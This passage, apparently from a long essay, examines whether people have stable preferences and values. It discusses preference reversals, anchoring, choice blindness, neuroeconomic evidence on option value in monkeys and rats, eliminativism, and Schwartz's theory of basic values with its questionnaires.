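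Slovic warns that this doesn't show the choices are right, because "overpriced" means only that the price is higher than the choices imply. Choosing seems to have a bias of its own. In another experiment, people considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When they had to choose, 67 per cent chose that one. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues think that people who are choosing tend to go by the most important consideration, which is easy to justify, while people filling in a number have to trade lives against money.

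Physicists don't have this problem with weight. A pan balance and a sliding scale show the same stone to be the heavier of two, so physicists don't need to ask which instrument measures the true weight.

### Plott's discovered preferences

Plott later proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996), that people do have consistent preferences but have to discover them. In his view, a person's first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and practice, feedback and incentives bring her choices closer to what she wants. If he is right, a laboratory session with unfamiliar bets is a poor place to look for preferences.

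Market experiments give this some support. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affect people's decisions inside and outside markets. Slovic credits them and an earlier pair of researchers with finally eliminating reversals in markets where people repeated the task and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Collins and James say only that the same work reduced the number of reversals.

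However, people might learn to be consistent without discovering anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in someone's preferences that can be filled in only one way from gaps that can be filled in several. In the first case, the person may have a complete preference she hasn't noticed yet, while in the second, nothing determines how she will fill the gap. Plott's view requires gaps of the first kind. One way to test for them is to give people different starting points and see whether they reach the same answer with practice.

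### Arbitrary prices

In the first experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each item at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw could make either answer binding, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

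A student might think an unfamiliar keyboard is worth whatever price someone mentions, so the other experiments used an unpleasant noise, which people could sample. Participants listened to a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. The experimenters asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. The gap didn't close over nine rounds, even though people heard the noise again in each round where their price was low enough.

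The most direct test of Plott's idea was an auction. Groups of six to eight people competed to be paid for listening to noises, after being asked a question that mentioned either 10 cents or $1. Within each group, the bids moved closer together as the rounds went on. But groups that had started from different figures didn't move towards each other, and they earned an average of 8 cents a noise in one condition and 59 cents in the other.

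Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had very little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. So the threefold difference in the keyboard prices is probably not typical, and preference reversals are much better evidence that how people are asked affects their answers.

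Even in the original experiments, much stayed the same. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball. People wanted more money for longer noises, whichever figure they had started from. In one experiment they also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the starting figure did not affect its rank. They seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was, but they had no rate for converting unpleasantness into cents.

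Ariely and colleagues explain the order and the arbitrariness by *precedent*. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle of wine will pay at least that much for a better one, because she remembers the first decision and wants to be consistent with it. A person who remembered all her choices and never contradicted them would satisfy the axioms of revealed preference. An economist could then use Afriat's method to construct a utility function for her, but the function would be arbitrary if her first choice was.

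It isn't clear how long such precedents last. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but returned to their earlier levels within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. He takes this to mean that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and aren't bound by them afterwards. That is a problem for the idea that the first choice fixes later ones, and also for the idea that people had no preferences before the decision, since the shifted preferences went back to what they had been.

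### Choice blindness

Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people gave different answers when the question was changed. Petter Johansson and Lars Hall secretly changed people's answers and found that people often accepted the altered answers as their own.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then secretly swapped some of the photographs, giving people the face they had turned down, and many didn't notice. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, point out that people in this kind of experiment also invent reasons for choices they didn't make and may come to like the swapped option more. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. Hall (2010) reports a version with tastes and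 smells, in which people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when one taste was cinnamon and apple and the other was bitter grapefruit.

Few people care deeply about jam, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a clipboard with twelve statements to rate from 1 to 9. One was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale as a way to fight crime and terrorism. The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When someone folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed another version, in which some statements had the opposite meaning. A person who had strongly agreed with forbidding the monitoring now appeared to have strongly agreed with permitting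 it.

The experimenters then asked people to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. People failed to correct just over half of the reversed statements, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Even when people had given a statement the highest or lowest possible rating, they missed the reversal about a third of the time. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else.

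But people were more likely to notice the change if they had agreed or disagreed strongly, which suggests that the ratings did measure something. The proportion of changes that people corrected also varied a lot between experiments. Participants corrected 61 per cent of the altered answers in *Self-delivered misinformation*, but 12 per cent and 41 per cent in the two experiments on political attitudes in *Depolarizing American voters*.

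The second paper also suggests a reason for this difference. The first experiment used a paper form, and hardly anyone has seen a paper form change by itself. Someone who sees her own marks beside a statement must either believe that she meant them or conclude that she made several large mistakes. The second experiment's procedure looked less like magic, so people could more easily blame the form. If this is right, people partly work out their attitudes from evidence, and a document in their own handwriting is strong evidence. They might be constructing their attitudes when asked, but they might also have real attitudes that they can't inspect very well. Similarly, Maya might accept a bank statement showing that she had bought a lamp she didn't remember, but she could still have preferences about lamps.

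### Is there anything underneath?

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater drew the most general conclusion from findings like these. He argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and preferences that explains what they say and do. When someone asks Maya why she took the cake, her brain makes up an answer there and then. In Chater's view, no therapist or brain scanner could find her true preference, because she doesn't have one. His explanation of why people are still fairly consistent is similar to that of Ariely and colleagues. Each improvised answer becomes a precedent for later ones, as a judge's ruling does in common law.

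Chater's view explains well how people put a price on a noise, but it is harder to extend to a woman who has drunk coffee on thirty mornings in a row. He would say that she is following her own precedents. A functionalist can reply that if those mornings have left her with a lasting state that reliably makes her choose coffee, that state does what a preference is supposed to do, and it doesn't matter that it began as an improvisation. The remaining disagreement is mainly about unfamiliar circumstances. Chater thinks her precedents leave her free to go either way, whereas a believer in hidden preferences thinks there is already a fact about which way she would go.

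In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff suggested a position between having a complete list of preferences and having none. People may have only a few basic values and have to work out what these imply for a particular question. The road-safety experiment fits this view well. Presumably nearly everyone who took part cared about saving lives and about not wasting money, both before and after being asked, but the amount of money they would give up for a life changed with the question. In a similar study that Slovic describes, 41 per cent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Presumably they cared about clean air even though they priced it lower.

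So constructed preferences are compatible with lasting values, because a person can value something without having a rate at which she would exchange it for other things. Maya may have cared about honesty for twenty years without ever having had a smallest sum for which she would lie. If so, her £40 claim is poor evidence of the price she puts on honesty, because she has no such price. But this defends values only in a rather thin sense, in which honesty and money both matter to Maya and the situation determines which matters more.

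### The inner rational agent

Many economists who accept the results of these experiments still judge policies by whether they give people what they prefer. Since people's choices depend on things like the order of the dishes on a counter, these economists often ask what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that correcting the person's errors would reveal a consistent set of preferences. They see no general reason to think that such an *inner rational agent* exists.

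Suppose Maya takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the canteen counter. She knows what both are like and hasn't made a mistake in reasoning. An economist might still blame her attention and ask what she would choose without that weakness. But if she simply wants whatever catches her eye, removing the supposed weakness doesn't reveal which she really prefers.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the view that people are better off when they get what they would prefer if they had accurate information and judged carefully. He argues that this view needs no inner agent. It requires preferences to be reasonably well informed and consistent, but does not specify the mental process that produces them. An economist can therefore check whether a person's preferences meet these conditions without assuming that a wiser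 self inside her already has them.

To show how, Fumagalli uses a method that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed. One option is clearly better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the options are presented. If her choice varies with the presentation, the economist should leave open which is better for her, unless he can show that one of the choices was a mistake, such as a misunderstanding of what was on offer. If Maya never takes the boiled liver when there is cake or fruit, both are better for her than liver, but the method doesn't determine whether cake or fruit is better for her.

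This is a fair answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent, but the more often people construct their preferences, the more often the method gives no answer. An economist who applied it to the business students could probably conclude that nearly all of them are better off with the keyboard than with the trackball, but not whether a typical student is better off with the keyboard or with $30. Economists who advise governments mostly need answers of the second kind. Infante and colleagues could also ask why choices that never vary should count as what is good for a person, which is a question about evaluative facts and not about whether she has the preference.

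### People who change when someone classifies them

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a process slower than forming a preference while answering a question. In this *looping effect*, experts classify people, the people learn of the classification and change in response, and the experts then have to revise it. People can accept a label, resist it or try to live up to it, whereas a quark is unaffected by what it is called.

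Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. After some sensational cases, a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970. More and more unhappy people then came to them with the symptoms. The early patients typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was seventeen, and psychiatrists had come to regard large numbers as part of the condition. A researcher who counted patients' personalities in 1972 and again in 1982 would have got different results even if both counts were accurate, because the diagnosis had changed the patients.

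Values seem at least as open to this. Suppose a consultant gives Maya's office a questionnaire and tells her she is an "integrity type". She may start to think of herself that way, turn down the next chance to pad a claim, and score higher on honesty the following year. The consultant will say the questionnaire predicted her behaviour, though he helped to cause it. She might equally find the label pompous and react against it.

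There may still be something real to measure when looping occurs. Some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, and the raised pressure is real. Maya's honesty may also be real after the consultant's visit, and she may keep it when nobody is testing her. But looping makes it harder to assume that her values were already fixed and that each questionnaire measured them with a little error. To find out how much the measurement contributed, a researcher would have to compare people who received their results with people who didn't.

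### Context as a variable

A modeller who thinks that people have stable preferences will treat the effects of wording, order and presentation as noise and try to average them out. If people construct their preferences when asked, the model has to include these effects. Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath did this in 1988, with models in which the trade-off between two features of an option depends on how the person is asked to respond.

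A very simplified model of this kind can reproduce the reversal between the two bets. Ignore the losses, and let someone score each bet by

chance of winning (in per cent) + *k* × prize (in dollars),

where *k* is how much weight she gives to the prize. Suppose that *k* is 3 when she chooses and 8 when she names a price:

| Task | *k* | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 3 | 99 + 12 = 111 | 33 + 48 = 81 |
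| Pricing | 8 | 99 + 32 = 131 | 33 + 128 = 161 |

She always chooses the safe bet and always puts a higher price on the long shot. A modeller who assumed a single *k* and averaged the two tasks would get 5.5. With that weight both bets score 121, so he would conclude that she is indifferent, although she never answers as an indifferent person would. More data wouldn't help him, and if he collected more prices than choices, his estimate would move towards 8.

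A model with a separate *k* for every occasion would fit any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations do, so a context variable is useful only if it predicts something new. Slovic and his colleagues reasoned that if people overprice long shots because the prizes and the prices are both in dollars, there should be fewer reversals when the prizes are things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass. When they tested this, the reversal rate fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

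Such a model can predict what a person will say when asked in a particular way, but it gives no guidance on which way of asking to use. Slovic quotes a paper he wrote with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein about surveys that put a money value on wetlands or clean air. They thought the designers of these surveys should see themselves as architects, who help people build a value they can defend, and "not as archaeologists". The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw the same difficulty in medicine. A doctor who explains two treatments and then asks which one the patient prefers may think she is leaving the decision to him. If he forms his preference while she is talking, her explanation already influences his decision, and MacLean thought she should exercise that influence consciously but without dominating him.

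## Whether the brain computes value

A gambler who chooses one bet and then puts a higher price on the other has given two conflicting answers about what he wants. Chater thinks the gambler's brain contains no right answer. Many neuroscientists, however, believe they have found neurons that register how much an animal wants each of its options. They call this quantity "value", but it is closer to an economist's utility than to Maya's lasting attitude towards honesty, so *option value* is a clearer name.

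The *common-currency hypothesis* is that the brain gives each option a number on a single scale and picks the option with the highest number. Cake might get 7 and a walk with a friend 5. Sripada (2026) explains in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that a common currency has to represent how much better one option is than another, not just how they rank.

Economists have used such numbers since 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli proposed that an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. Most economists never claimed that the numbers are in anyone's brain. Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he knew geometry. Neuroeconomists, who study brains while people or animals choose, generally do claim that the numbers are in the brain. One of their arguments, which Sripada calls "How else?", is that any other way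 of comparing dissimilar things would be far too complicated. A brain would have to store 4,950 separate comparisons to cover every pair of 100 goods, but only 100 numbers if it used a common scale.

### Monkeys choosing juice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from single neurons while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The orbitofrontal cortex is a part of the brain just above the eyes. A monkey can't say how much it likes grape juice, so they inferred this from its choices. Suppose a monkey takes one drop of grape juice over one or two drops of apple, takes the apple when it can have four drops, and is equally likely to take either when there are three. One drop of grape is then worth three of apple to that monkey, and the experimenters can express every offer in drops of apple:

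| Offer | Monkey takes | Value of grape offer | Value of apple offer | Value of chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape, 2 apple | Grape | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 grape, 5 apple | Apple | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 grape, 5 apple | Grape | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) review this work in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*. Some neurons' firing varied with the value of one of the offers, as in the third or fourth column. Other neurons' firing varied with the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. In this example, such a neuron would fire at the same rate when the monkey chose one drop of grape as when it chose three of apple. In a third group, firing depended only on which juice the monkey had chosen. These variables explained the neurons' activity better than others the experimenters tried, such as the difference between the two values. The activity did not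 depend on which side the apple juice was on or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

Later experiments found similar signals when monkeys had to wait or work for their juice. In one experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons' activity matched the rate at which the monkeys made this trade.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) reported in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* that a neuron's response to one juice usually doesn't depend on which other juice is available. If each option keeps the same value whatever the alternatives are, preferences can't run in a circle. However, the neurons do adapt to the range of values on offer. Two drops after a series of small offers might produce as much firing as ten drops after a series of large ones. An observer therefore has to know what the monkey has recently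 been offered to read a value from a firing rate.

### Hayden and Niv's case against option values

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), argue that brains don't normally choose in this way. They define value strictly, as a single number for an item's worth on a scale that covers all kinds of goods. An item has this value by itself, not only in comparison with something else.

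Hayden and Niv think people rarely need to put a number on what an option is worth. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't work out the value of each, because she wants the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she needs to get somewhere. When two options are about equally good, she can pick at random or take what she took last time. Hayden and Niv accept that brains can perhaps calculate option values when they need to, but doubt that this is the main way anyone decides.

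They also object that experimenters can measure an option's value only by choices, which depend on other things too. A monkey may press the same button again out of habit, and people choose an option more often after an experimenter draws their attention to it. The experimenter could say that attention raised the option's value, or that repeating a choice has its own value. But if he adjusts the values to fit every choice, saying that the monkey chose the option with the highest value explains nothing.

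Finding neurons whose firing matches a monkey's preferences perfectly wouldn't remove this circularity. To show that the neurons register value and not just preference, an experimenter would need a case in which the two differ, but couldn't recognise one if preferences were the only measure of value. Hayden and Niv call this problem insurmountable.

That objection seems too strong. Early makers of thermometers couldn't check them against temperature itself either, and they came to trust them partly because different kinds of thermometer agreed. Measures of what people want agree less well, since people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Perhaps the measures agree well enough when a thirsty monkey chooses between two juices. If so, the objection counts more against the idea of a single scale for everything.

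Hayden and Niv's worry about confounding is more practical. A monkey that expects its favourite juice also pays more attention and moves more vigorously, and either could change the neurons' activity. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* describes epilepsy patients who repeatedly reported how much they valued various snacks. Activity rose with the reported value at many brain sites, including the orbitofrontal cortex, but attention or excitement might produce the same pattern.

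Neurons might also register what an option is without registering its worth. In a 2016 experiment, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis could tell from monkeys' orbitofrontal activity which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, a picture signaled. But the neurons could have distinguished the four amounts without representing any of them as worth more than another. Hayden and Niv propose showing a monkey two offers of 0.05 ml together, in a combination new to it. If the neurons add up values on a common scale, they should respond as they do to a single offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this.

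### Choosing without a number

Hayden and Niv describe several ways to choose between options without giving each one an overall value. Someone looking for a flat might compare two flats on rent and take the cheaper one if the difference is large. If it isn't, she moves on to the next most important consideration, such as size. This *priority heuristic* explains several well-known oddities in people's choices, including some circular preferences.

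An observer could easily mistake such a process for valuation. When a swarm of bees needs a new home, scouts visit possible sites, which differ in about twenty features that matter to bees. Each scout checks only three or four of these features, badly, and signals to the others if the site seems good enough. More bees then visit the sites that already have support, until the swarm settles on one. No bee has worked out what any site is worth, but the scouts' signals correlate weakly with the quality of the sites.

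Animals can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In one kind of learning program, called an actor-critic model, the critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole. When an action brings more than that, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor may always press the third lever. It then gets the most juice available, but its tendencies no longer show that the fourth lever is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

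There is some evidence that people learn like this. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair. People could be adjusting the values of options to each context, but then the values wouldn't be on one fixed scale.

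Sripada replies that the critic's rewards are a common currency. A program that learns from both food and safety has to add them together to compute whether an action went better than expected. On this view, the brain uses a common scale when it learns, even if it doesn't use one when it chooses. Hayden and Niv had already granted that such models require a common currency of reward in this sense, so they and Sripada disagree less than it seems.

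Sripada makes a similar point about heuristics. People use different shortcuts for different problems, and there is evidence that they learn which ones are worth the time and effort. Value may therefore explain why the flat-hunter compared rents first. But Sripada concedes that once the flat-hunter is using the heuristic, she doesn't choose between the flats directly by their value. This account makes the common-currency hypothesis more believable, but it gives up the simple version in which each flat always gets a number before she decides.

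### Switching neurons off and on

Recordings can't show whether these neurons help produce choices or only register them. To find out, experimenters have to interfere with the neurons and see whether the choices change.

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, inactivated the part of the orbitofrontal cortex nearest the midline in rats. The rats still chose between goods as before. The same inactivation did disrupt another task, in which each reward takes more work than the last, so the procedure was having an effect. The researchers had previously inactivated the lateral part, further from the midline, and that hadn't affected rats' choices either.

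In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues got a different result by passing a current through the central orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. In their first experiment, two monkeys saw two offers of juice, one after the other. On about half of the trials, the researchers applied a strong current (at least 100 microamps) during one of the offers. In the 29 sessions where the current ran during the first offer, the monkeys' choices shifted towards the second. In the 25 sessions where it ran during the second offer, their choices shifted towards the first and also became more erratic.

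The current may have disrupted how the monkeys valued the juice on the screen, or it may have distracted them from that juice. Either effect would shift their choices in the same direction.

Their second experiment is harder to explain away. Two monkeys saw both offers at once while a weaker current of 50 microamps excited the neurons. The neurons for the two juices are mixed together, so the current should excite both groups equally. But because each group adapts to its own range of values, the same extra firing should add more value to the juice whose offers cover the wider range.

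Suppose the grape offers cover a range of 12 (in drops of apple) and the apple offers a range of 6. If the current raises firing by a tenth of its range, it adds 1.2 to the grape juice and 0.6 to the apple. One drop of grape used to be worth three of apple, and now the monkey should be indifferent between one drop of grape and 3.6 of apple. In general, the exchange rate should change by

*s* × (range of grape values − range of apple values),

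where *s* is the fraction of the firing range that the current adds.

Across 96 sessions (after excluding one outlier), the monkeys' choices tended to shift towards the juice offered in the wider range of amounts. The correlation was modest, at about 0.34. Simple distraction wouldn't explain it, because distraction wouldn't depend on the range. In 33 cases the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts, and the shift usually changed in the predicted direction.

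The rat and monkey results conflict less directly than they seem to, because Gardner and colleagues' 2018 experiment and Ballesta and colleagues' experiments targeted different regions. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to the central region in monkeys impairs choices that depend on value, while damage to the medial region doesn't. The earlier null result in lateral cortex is harder to reconcile with the monkey results, but Gore, Hernandez and colleagues found in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) that rats did need activity in the ventrolateral part, towards the underside and the outer edge, to make economic decisions. Rats may also be a poor guide to monkeys, because separate groups of rat neurons seem to register the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, without combining the two.

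The stimulation experiments are therefore good evidence that something like option value helps cause monkeys' choices between juices. They are weaker evidence for a universal scale. The second experiment worked because the neurons adapt to the range on offer, so the same firing rate stands for different amounts of value on different days. Hayden and Niv think a code for relative preference better explains results like this. But Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, considering similar findings ten years earlier, thought a neuron could adapt in this way and still register how much better one offer is than another, as a true scale requires.

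### Comparing before evaluating

More recent experiments complicate both positions. In the juice experiments with electrical stimulation, the colour of squares on a screen showed the type of juice and their number showed the amount, so monkeys saw both features together. Perkins and Rich gave each feature a separate cue and tracked where monkeys looked (*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, 2025). Orbitofrontal neurons registered the value of the feature a monkey was attending to, regardless of the option's other features.

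Hayden took this as evidence that neuroeconomists had the order backwards. In the standard model, a person deciding between a cupcake and a pear works out what each is worth and then compares the two values. Hayden (2025) suggests in *Compare first, evaluate later* that the brain compares the options before it evaluates them.

Sripada defends a kind of model that could fit this result. A person's attention moves from one feature to another, and she compares the options on whichever feature she is considering. The advantages add up until one option is far enough ahead to be chosen. The model also explains why a new option can change the balance between two old ones. Suppose one job candidate is hard-working, another is charming, and each appeals to about half of the people choosing. If a second charming candidate applies, the two charming ones split the support that charm attracts, while the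 hard-working one keeps hers. The model still uses a common scale, but it doesn't give each candidate a fixed number.

The strongest recent evidence for a common scale comes from the amygdala, a deeper structure that also affects such choices. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) tested whether two monkeys' choices met a requirement of utility theory. If someone ranks three gambles, she should find some mixture of the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one, as Maya did with coffee and a coin toss for tea or water. The monkeys' choices met the requirement. When the monkeys saw cues for different amounts and probabilities of reward but had nothing to choose, neurons in the amygdala responded equally to cues between which the monkeys were indifferent. Planning an action is unlikely to explain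 this, though attention could still play a part.

Neuroscientists therefore have good evidence, some of it causal, that the brain has graded signals combining different features of simple rewards. The evidence that the brain uses a single scale for every choice is much weaker, and Sripada doesn't claim that it does.

### Churchland's eliminativism

Hayden and Niv want neuroscientists to stop assuming that choices depend on option values. The philosopher Paul Churchland challenged the broader assumption that people act on beliefs and desires. In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), he argued that beliefs and desires belong to an everyday theory about what makes people act. When someone says that Maya went to the canteen because she wanted cake and believed there was some, they are applying this theory, and like any theory it could be false. Chemists once explained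 burning by a substance called phlogiston, which was supposed to escape from burning things, but they eventually concluded that it didn't exist. Churchland thought that beliefs and desires would probably turn out not to exist either.

He pointed out that the everyday theory explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how babies learn. It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and it fits badly with what biologists have discovered about the brain. If he was right, Maya has no values either, because valuing honesty means having the kind of attitude towards it that the theory describes.

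Functionalists usually reply that a belief or desire is whatever does a certain job, so neuroscientists don't refute the theory by failing to find a separate piece of brain for each one. Two computers can both play chess by running the same program, even if their chips are different. Churchland answered that alchemists could have protected their theory in the same way. They believed that metals shine and melt because of spirits inside them, and they could have defined a spirit as whatever in a metal makes it shine and melt.

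His answer shows that functionalism can't rescue a theory by definition alone, because something has to do most of the job the theory describes. Nothing does what phlogiston was supposed to do, but the case for beliefs and desires seems stronger. If Maya says she will meet a friend at the station at six on Friday, the friend can predict where she will be without knowing anything about her brain. A defender of everyday psychology can add that explaining sleep was never part of its job. Churchland's argument therefore seems stronger against the details of everyday psychology than against the claim that people want and believe things.

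### Option values and a person's values

If experiments showed that no brain ever represents options on a common scale, the model in which the brain scores each option and picks the highest score would be false. But Maya could still value honesty, because she could have a lasting attitude of treating it as important, and of seeing that importance as justified, without her brain giving it a score.

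One way to choose without giving each option an overall value is *elimination by aspects*, in which a person rules out every option that lacks an essential feature, then repeats this with other features until one option is left. Maya might fill in most of her expense forms this way, ruling out any false claim and then picking the quickest way to complete the rest. She wouldn't give honesty a number, but someone who won't consider a lie surely values honesty at least as much as someone who works out what each lie would earn.

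Finding the signal would not show that people have values either. A monkey's neurons may register exactly how much it wants grape juice, but that is no evidence that the monkey thinks grape juice is important or that its preference is justified. Maya's four o'clock cigarette might well produce a strong signal too, although she wishes she didn't want it.

In WashU's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (2020), Padoa-Schioppa suggests that people probably use the same circuit for much bigger decisions, even which career to follow or whom to marry. If so, the circuit might explain how £40 came to outweigh honesty on the evening Maya filled in the form. It wouldn't explain why she cares about honesty, or show whether she has cared about it for years.

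Some discoveries about the brain could count against her having the value. Suppose one mechanism keeps her honest at work and another keeps her honest with friends, and changing one never affects the other. She would then have two dispositions and no general attitude to honesty. Researchers could look for this without measuring brain activity, by asking people about honesty in many different situations and checking whether those who care more about it in one also care more about it in the others.

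## What value questionnaires find and how well they predict behaviour

Psychologists who study values usually ask people how important honesty and a few dozen other things are to them in general, rather than in many different situations. They then check whether the answers predict what those people do. The American psychologist Milton Rokeach made this approach popular around 1970. He gave people two lists of 18 values, one of goals, such as freedom and equality, and one of ways to behave, such as being honest or ambitious, and asked them to rank each list by importance.

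Ranking stops people from calling every value very important, but Rokeach had no theory of which values belong on a list or how they are related. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) call his catalogue and others like it "more or less arbitrary". In 1992, the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed the theory that most psychologists in the field now use.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz defined values as goals that matter across many situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. He argued that people everywhere have to meet their bodily needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going, and he derived ten values from these requirements. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, later divided the ten into 19:

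| Original value | What the person aims for | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Not divided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Not divided |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Not divided |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
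| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Tradition | Keeping up customs and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Conformity | Not upsetting people or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The list forms a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. One act can often serve neighbouring values, but usually not opposite ones. For example, someone who gives up her job to sail round the world gains stimulation and self-direction but loses security. Schwartz compares the values to the colours on a colour wheel, which blend into one another, so researchers can divide the circle into 10 or 19 parts, depending on how much detail they need.

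Honesty counts towards benevolence on Schwartz's first questionnaire, as do being helpful and forgiving, so it isn't a separate part. If Maya rated either honesty or forgiveness highly, her benevolence score would rise.

### Two ways of asking

That first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 57 abstract values with short explanations, and people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. It worked less well with teenagers and people with little schooling, so Schwartz wrote another, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in a sentence, without using the word "values", and people say how similar that person is to them. An example is "It is important to her to care for nature".

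Four of the six answers in the revised version express some degree of similarity. Schwartz made the scale lopsided because people tend to think they ought to care about most of the things described, and few say a portrait is nothing like them. He also asks people to compare the person described with themselves, not the reverse, which should make them think about the one goal in the sentence instead of their own looks or reputation.

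Some people still give high ratings to everything. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all her answers, a step called *centring*. Suppose Ana's average is 5 and she rates achievement at 5, while Ben's average is 3.5 and he rates it at 4.5. Ana's centred score is 0 and Ben's is 1, so achievement is a higher priority for Ben, even though he rated it lower than Ana did.

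Centring makes each person's scores add up to zero, so anyone who scores higher on one value has to score lower on others. If people's ratings of ten values were equally variable and uncorrelated, centring would give every pair a correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11. Some of the apparent conflict between values therefore comes from centring. But in this case centring affects every pair equally, so it couldn't arrange the values in a circle.

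### How often the circle appears

*Multidimensional scaling* turns questionnaire answers into a map, much as a computer can draw a rough map of a country from a table of distances between its towns. It puts two questions close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly. If Schwartz is right, the questions about each value should form a cluster, and the clusters should lie in a ring in the order he predicted.

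In the 2012 study, 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries answered a new set of 57 questions. In 80 per cent of the samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region on the map. The standard was fairly lenient, since the boundaries between regions could bend and the researchers had already dropped nine questions that fitted badly. They also started the computer's search from the circle they expected, although a different starting point gave very similar results. In all 15 samples, benevolence and universalism had swapped places, so benevolence was mostly next to self-direction.

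Schwartz and Cieciuch later collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. On a map that gave each group equal weight, all 19 values appeared in the order the theory predicted. The theory had by then been revised to also place benevolence beside self-direction, in line with the earlier result, but that revision was made before most of these answers were available.

Schwartz and Cieciuch then compared each group's map with the average one. All 49 groups matched it closely in one direction, and 40 in the other. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match in the second. Many groups also didn't distinguish well between achievement and the two kinds of power. The model that separated these three values met all the usual standards in only 22 groups, and it fitted worse in less developed countries. They suggest that where life is precarious, people may have less reason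 to distinguish between kinds of self-interest.

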